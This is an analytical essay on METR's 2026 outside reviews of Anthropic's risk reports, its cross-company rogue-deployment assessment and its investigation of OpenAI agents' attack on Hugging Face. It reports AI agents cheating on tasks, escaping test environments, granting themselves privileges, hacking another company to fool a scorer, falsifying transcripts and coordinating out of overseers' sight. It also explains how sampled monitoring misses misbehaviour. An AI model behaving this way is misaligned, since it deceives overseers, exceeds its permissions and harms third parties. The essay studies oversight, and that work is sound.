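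METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It still used redacted information of this sort to judge how capable the models were and whether the argument also applied to Opus 4.1.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

The next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, had a tighter schedule. METR received the report on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR published a review of each version on 12 March, and METR (2026) advised readers to consult the review of the original report.

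METR removed two significant and six minor issues in response to the revision, along with one that private correspondence had already resolved. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as a possible source of dangerous goals. METR pointed out that other stages of training could produce such goals too. The second was that Anthropic needed to state more clearly, ideally in a testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Two of the minor issues were assertions that Anthropic had made without explaining its reasons.

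All of these objections were about the report's argument. METR does not mention any new experiment or safeguard among its reasons for dropping them, so the revision seems to have improved the report without changing the model or its protections. A clearer argument does not lower the risk, but it is useful because readers can find its weak points more easily.

The second version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) still lists six significant and nine minor issues. METR's main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic looks for bad behaviour in simulated situations. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is in a simulation, and METR thought Anthropic had not investigated this enough. METR declined to endorse one of the four key claims in Anthropic's report, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals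 from the assessment, and marked its own view as "uncertain".

METR had some evidence of its own for this doubt. While measuring how long a task each model could manage, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software for the two models and didn't check them for cheating in the same way. METR worried that an assessment that misses mild misbehaviour might also miss something worse, though it didn't regard the cheating as a sign of a coherent plan to cause harm.

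Some of the advice in METR's first sabotage review had accomplished little by the time of the second. In October 2025 METR suggested testing whether models can tell an evaluation from real use, and in March 2026 its main disagreement centred on that question. METR had also asked for better ways to establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and its second major objection to the new report concerned the same problem.

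The Opus 4.6 report was worse than the pilot in one respect. Anthropic had stated in 2025 that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. The new report omitted this condition. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, but it was still missing on 3 March.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Relying on that evidence was reasonable in March, but the evidence would not have been available to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

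### The survey of 16 employees

The weakest part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. It reported that none thought so.

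Five of them had first answered differently. Three had said it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five by direct message and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In March METR treated this as a minor issue, writing that Anthropic had somewhat overstated the result and that the five might have felt pressure to change their answers.

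METR examined the survey much more closely that spring, after seeing the actual questions, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In that section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of Anthropic's junior researchers, and that the danger of AI automating research in any field was therefore very low. The survey was its main evidence.

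The lowest answer an employee could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as fifteen who each put it at 1%. Anthropic wanted to show that a catastrophe was very unlikely, and the difference between 40% and 1% is most of what matters for that purpose.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the threshold that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so anyone who had misread the question and given an answer that implied a lower risk had no similar chance to reconsider. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured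 anyone. It was also sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because its own randomised trials with software developers had suggested otherwise.

The count was also wrong. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer. METR had taken Anthropic's account on trust and repeated in its March review that all five had changed their answers. It learned of the mistake only when Anthropic gave it more detail.

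METR had two broader objections to the argument. The first was that Anthropic assumed, without explicitly arguing for it, that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons. The second was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, though progress could still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments and humans only decided what to study.

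METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate" but accepted its conclusion, because of METR's own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous science. METR says that without this outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, and might have classed some of the issues as critical.

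This is the harshest and arguably the most useful verdict in the three reviews. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have learned that its staff unanimously ruled out the danger. But the practical stakes were low by then, because the model had been on the market for months and METR didn't think it was dangerous.

METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and either adding an option for chances below 1% or letting respondents give any percentage. It also suggested tracking other signs of faster progress, such as how efficient Anthropic's algorithms are becoming. Both reviews concerned a survey that Anthropic had already carried out, so neither can show whether the company took this advice for its next model.

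### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. In it, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported. METR's *Updates* lists a review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October and a review of its automated research section on 5 November.

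In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, apparently about the October review, thezvi writes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. If so, METR reached much the same kind of verdict as it had in May. Anthropic had raised the rating more than two months before the October review appeared, so the review can't explain the change. METR's earlier criticism of the alignment assessment may have contributed, but so may Anthropic's own experience with newer models.

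METR also lists no review of the report's section on chemical and biological weapons. It had not reviewed the corresponding sections of the February report either, and says it lacks expertise in those weapons. The Next Web thought this section contained the most serious disclosure, which was that Anthropic had not run its biological misuse classifiers on a large number of conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anyone who hears that METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report could easily assume it checked the whole report.

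Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. thezvi (2026), who was at first sceptical of the reports, credits the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* with voluntarily revealing a good deal, some of it alarming. Having to write a detailed report may therefore do some good even when no outsider checks it.

### Did METR's advice widen Anthropic's monitoring?

Most of METR's recommendations are for more research or better explanations, but one from March 2026 is for a change in daily practice. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for much of their work, and an automatic system checked only 10% of this use for signs of misbehaviour. METR recommended raising that to nearly 100%.

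It is easy to see why. A model that misbehaves once has a 90% chance of escaping a monitor that checks a random tenth of its work. If it misbehaves ten times, independently, the chance that the monitor sees none of it is still about 35%. (The monitor might also look at the right session and fail to notice anything, so these figures are on the generous side.)

The recommendation is specific enough that a later figure from Anthropic could show whether coverage rose. METR's May review, which dealt with automated research, gave no newer figure. Even if Anthropic now monitors everything, nobody outside the company could prove that METR's advice was the reason.

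Anthropic had several other reasons to expand its monitoring in 2026. On 26 March, two weeks after the review came out, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Hacking incidents involving Claude, which thezvi mentions among the criticisms of the company, would also have been a reason for closer supervision, whatever any reviewer had written. Anthropic's own staff reviewed the same sabotage report and may have recommended the same thing earlier. More capable models also do more of the company's work, which makes low monitoring coverage harder to defend.

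Anthropic's plans from before 11 February, or an internal decision that cites METR's recommendation, would help establish the cause. The correction about the chain of thought is much better evidence of influence, because METR recorded what Anthropic believed before the question, what Anthropic found afterwards, and which document it then changed.

### What the issue counts measure

| Review | Fewer issues after revision | Issues left | METR's view of the main conclusion |
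|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | 3 significant, 8 minor (net) | 3 significant, 9 minor | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 2 significant, 6 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | Agreed, partly because weeks of public use had been uneventful |
| Automated research, May 2026 | 1 significant, 1 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |

The numbers fall after every revision, which suggests that Anthropic answers some of the criticism. They don't measure much beyond that, because METR decides what counts as one issue, how serious it is and when Anthropic has resolved it, and no one else repeats the assessment.

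The staff survey shows how much depends on these decisions. In March METR listed one minor issue about it. In May the updated review listed five issues about the same survey, two of them significant, and the original review had listed the missing answer as a further significant issue. By then METR had seen the questions and Anthropic was relying more heavily on the answers, though the survey was no worse than before.

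METR also gave credit for changes before Anthropic had published them. Its updated review in May removed the issue of the missing answer because METR assumed that Anthropic would correct its statement about it. METR disclosed this and recommended that readers use the original review, but a lower count of issues in such a case reflects a correction that METR expected.

### Answers on trust and the right to veto

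METR can compare Anthropic's statements with one another and with its own tests, but it has to rely on what staff say about much of what happens inside the company. In the Opus 4.6 review, for example, METR initially had a significant issue with Anthropic's evidence from an AI system that scanned its training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. Anthropic then privately shared more results and explained that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which people had briefly checked instead. METR reduced the issue to a minor one. That may well have been right, but readers can't see the results or check them.

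In the same correspondence, Anthropic admitted that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reassured METR about the model, but also made it slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in the other experiments. By November METR was working directly with Anthropic's internal data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This access reduces METR's dependence on Anthropic but doesn't end it.

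Publication was also up to Anthropic. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review for confidential information before publication. This led to no changes in the pilot review or the May review. In the March review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and said that none of its main conclusions depended on the omitted detail.

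For the March and May reviews, however, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions in future. The veto was less dangerous than it sounds because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, at any point, that it was reviewing the report. If the company had then blocked the review, people could have noticed that it never appeared.

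Anthropic did not use the veto, even against a review that called its evidence inadequate. It deserves credit for that, but METR accepted the company's main conclusion in all three of these reviews, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to let METR publish a finding that one of its models was too dangerous to use.

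## METR's access to internal data at four companies, then at Anthropic

METR's written reviews started from Anthropic's own account of the risk. In 2026 METR also carried out two assessments in which it gathered evidence inside companies and wrote the account itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first. In the second, an eleven-week study of Anthropic alone, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for that study but then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

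### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published the results of the first assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that companies use for their own work could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Testing a model just before release doesn't answer this question well, because the company may already have been using the model internally for some time. The answer also depends on how closely the company watches its agents. METR therefore assessed each company as a whole, and designed an exercise it could repeat periodically instead of waiting for a new release. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

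The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited chain of thought. The companies also told METR what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR added its own tests of public models and the results of a separate exercise, initiated by an Anthropic employee, in which it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring.

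METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one withstand strong security and monitoring. It expected them to become substantially better at this within months.

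The report also documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra privileges, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. These incidents show that the question about motive was not purely theoretical, but their number doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, since nobody knows how many incidents the companies missed.

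### Private reports and silent exits

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm, advised METR on structuring and negotiating the assessment.

None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. This was better than the terms of METR's March and May reviews for Anthropic, which the company could have vetoed. METR sent the four companies a draft as notice a week before publication, then made minor corrections and added some information that they suggested.

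The companies could still keep bad news from the public, for instance by redacting or anonymising information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. It did not mark where it had left out some interesting details that supported its main claims.

Any company could also withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Since the private report came first, a company could read METR's verdict and then drop out without the public learning that it had taken part. This gave each company almost a veto over the publication of its own results. There is no evidence that any company withdrew, but the public would not see a silent withdrawal.

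METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced its decision to accept the silent exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases, it also avoided making unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

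Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary caution. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because a company whose monitoring is worse than its competitors' has less reason to improve if nobody can tell. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to think they are wrong. But one reader commented under its post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, and this seems right. METR could not have written the report without companies willing to give it access, and Google or Meta could have refused with little consequence to themselves.

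### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

The second assessment looked at a different danger, that AI will speed up AI development. If that happens on a large enough scale, models could suddenly acquire extreme and risky abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold, which METR staff call "dramatic acceleration", for how much AI speeds up research. It serves as an early warning, so a company can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic discussed whether AI assistance made its research at least twice as fast as it would have been otherwise.

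Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated research as low, but in the view of ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with noticeably less conviction than before because its best tests could no longer measure the models' limits. The same problem had led to the February survey of 16 employees.

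METR read a private version of the August report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

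The public statement accurately summarised Anthropic's best guess, but a reader would have concluded that the company was safely below the line, when its own staff thought it might already be over it. Nobody could have noticed the difference without also seeing the internal version.

In August, thezvi noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report. Anthropic itself had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

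### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As usual, it took no payment but used the company's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR several kinds of evidence:

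- Test scores for unreleased models, with examples of the tasks.
- Records of how much computing power it had used for training, and how much more efficient its training methods had become.
- Headcount, and information on which employees were responsible for which advances.
- Code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys about how much AI helped.
- About fifteen interviews with important staff.

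Two of Anthropic's own specialists in measuring acceleration met METR frequently, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. This help was valuable, but it also meant that METR learned much of what it knew from people with their own views on the question. Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive, in what METR described as a small number of cases, and kept certain topics out of the interviews. These details come from the passages of METR's report quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

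Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). So Anthropic did not suppress a finding, but METR had no way to insist on the check. The check would have covered the company's conduct, whereas most of the remaining work was about the pace of research.

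There was also a possible conflict of interest, because one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was sensible, but the problem will probably recur because few people have the skills for this work and AI companies want to hire them.

### Measuring the rate of progress

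METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one.

METR considered this figure along with the interviews, the surveys and the redacted evidence, and arrived at a rougher estimate.

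| Estimate | Later rate as a multiple of the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| Index, with other choices in the analysis | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 | Not given by Bot Mutiny |

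The third row is probably more important than the confidence interval. That interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers the statistical uncertainty if METR's preferred method is right. Other reasonable choices gave estimates as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers also needs explaining, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case the later rise looks too steep and some of the apparent acceleration never happened. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

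Access made a large difference here because much of the acceleration showed up in models the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

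Their inclusion also helps explain why METR's figure was higher than the ones Anthropic had recently published. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes when it releases models, had given estimates of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 for a Haiku model. System cards are timed to releases, so they are less suited to measuring a trend across several unreleased models. The longer assessment let METR follow that trend until late October.

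### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

The acceleration could have had causes other than AI, such as Anthropic hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that training compute was not the explanation, since its growth had not accelerated. It guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

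In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had reported about half that gain. METR found such answers hard to interpret. Even if they were accurate, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. This could be why progress doubled while reported productivity rose twelvefold.

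METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it used to be, whereas Anthropic's August statement was about whether research was twice as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose that the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and that AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). The calculation is crude, and METR's ranges are wide enough to include a true doubling, but it shows that METR's headline figure does not settle whether Anthropic was right in August.

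METR listed many reasons why it might be wrong. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than METR realised.

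NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, and Brinsa attributes the estimate of a doubling to most of the staff who worked on the assessment. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. This makes the result somewhat more credible.

Most worryingly, METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in computing power, data or new methods that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. It also reported that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

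### Whether the July models had crossed the threshold

METR published a second report on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR used the evidence from the eleven weeks to judge Anthropic's August claims about the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

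The two findings are compatible. Models can make research much faster while people still direct the work and can stop it, and faster research is not in itself a catastrophe. If Anthropic crossed the threshold in July without acknowledging it, it had less time to prepare than its public report implied.

METR's verdict also differed in kind from its verdict in May, when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence, partly because Anthropic had considered only full automation. In August Anthropic addressed acceleration, and it had internal figures that METR could use in calculations. METR's criticism may have had some influence on this, but the models had improved so much that Anthropic would have had to discuss acceleration anyway.

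Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. She wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. This was her own opinion. She was writing in November, and Anthropic had trained several better models since July, so her view is compatible with the review's uncertainty about July.

### What Anthropic removed

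METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, though METR remained free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, details about bottlenecks, forecasts for future models, and the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

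Readers know this because the rules that METR set out on 14 October in its approach to transparency gave it the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It says that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

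This is a clear improvement on the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR mentioned only the redactions that it considered highly relevant. The terms varied a good deal over the year:

| | Frontier Risk Report, May | Review of the misalignment section, October | Assessment of acceleration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews |
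| What the company could do | Redact its information or leave silently | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redact any non-public information |
| What the company removed | Nothing important beyond what METR noted | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |

The October review appears in the table because it shows that a company's formal powers are a poor guide to what it will remove. Anthropic could have blocked that review entirely, yet it made no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's report. They had much less secret material to draw on, so Anthropic had less to remove. Reviewers with deeper access can expect the company to cut more.

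Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish gave the same reason in public and added that the information was commercially sensitive. He argued that a detailed account of what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought the company had made the right choice but was still weighing it.

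The argument about competitors is serious, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for it is a bad idea. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which motive applied to which passage. NDTV reported that Anthropic was preparing that month to sell shares to the public. Investors might well see a doubling in the rate of progress as good news, so Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish that number is only weak evidence that it would allow a finding that was bad for business.

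METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. A second opinion would help most in such circumstances, but nobody without access can give one. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. According to a German translation, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, it also concedes that its report does not make the evidence transparent.

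The evidence that remains public is mainly the index and the other estimates, which are not very strong on their own, given the range of 1.1 to 2.9. thezvi infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. This may be true, because METR's conclusions rest partly on redacted findings. But readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence was stronger, or whether it was as ambiguous as the published evidence and METR interpreted it in light of what staff had told it.

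One remedy would be to let another assessor read the full report and say whether it supports the conclusions, which would not reveal anything to competitors. thezvi suggests going further and having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. He would have preferred fewer redactions but still considered the report worth having.

METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still criticised the redactions, more openly than it had in May. But METR has to worry about losing access each time, and readers see only the criticisms it decides to make.

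### Anthropic's response

McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that he shared many of them. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security. He did not say whether the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, and he announced no immediate change to the policy or to the company's safeguards.

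If Anthropic announces that it has crossed the threshold, it will be hard to tell whether METR changed the company's mind. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic already called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two. In September, while METR was still collecting data, chief executive Dario Amodei publicly named AI's growing role in building AI as a concern. METR's clearest contribution was to tell the public that Anthropic had been less sure in private than the public version of the August report suggested.

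## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

METR's work at Anthropic was about harm that AI might cause later, but its investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was about harm that had already happened. OpenAI let the investigators read more than a thousand records of its agents' actions and reasoning, but it set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

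In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on the two models escaped their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the next day.

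### How two days became six

OpenAI then announced that it would work with METR on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July, and the work began that evening. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as a contractor. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how OpenAI's data changed during the work.

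The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and received about 200 others. The full contents of an unauthorised message board, which the agents had used to coordinate, arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators therefore warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

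OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. On 3 August they had proposed a much broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts because collecting the rest would take a long time. The investigators then tested how complete the transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board, found 15 that concerned the attack, and could trace only 3 of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

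For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a likely author. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this, and a report based on only the first two visits would have left out one of the most important findings.

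As usual, METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than the three investigators could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. They didn't notice it lying but couldn't rule that out, and they found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They checked what they could by hand. A model from another developer would have provided a useful second opinion, though OpenAI might not have wanted to share confidential transcripts with a competitor.

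### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that they were trying to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board. But the agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer checked for answers obtained by cheating and would reject them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

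The distinction matters because an agent that steals an answer is taking a shortcut, while one that breaks into another company to disguise its cheating is trying to deceive the people or systems supervising it. OpenAI came closer to the investigators' view in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The post still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but acknowledges that many agents continued the attack because of the scorer, days after they had found the right answer.

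The accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents successfully faked the record of a command or its result, all in small tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the ones the agents faked, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

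The two accounts also differ in emphasis. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to join the attack or objected to particular tactics. Wijk and colleagues indicate how unusual such agents were. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

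OpenAI disclosed more about its own mistakes. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. It made repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Axios based its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on these disclosures.

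OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but they are the part that most needed an outside check. The agreement with METR excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, whether its safeguards had worked, and what it planned to do next. It also excluded events in training before 26 June and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators looked almost entirely at the week from 7 July.

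The outside report filled some gaps in OpenAI's account. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. The investigators didn't reproduce them either, but reported that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other method would fail. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's technical report for including almost none of the models' own reasoning. The investigators quoted that reasoning at length, although OpenAI limited how much they could use.

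### What OpenAI cut and what the investigators changed

OpenAI had agreed to let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides worked out wording to describe the redactions, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed parts of some agents' names, figures about the size of the transcripts, and details of how the investigators had estimated the missing data. The most important cut was probably information about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model behind most of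 the attack, which would help outsiders judge whether the company's other models might behave the same way. OpenAI disclosed some of this information in its own report, explaining that it had trained the model for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

OpenAI sent comments or redactions on four occasions between 2 and 24 August. Wijk and colleagues say they made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers can see roughly what OpenAI removed, but because Wijk and colleagues don't list their changes, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's comments made a criticism milder.

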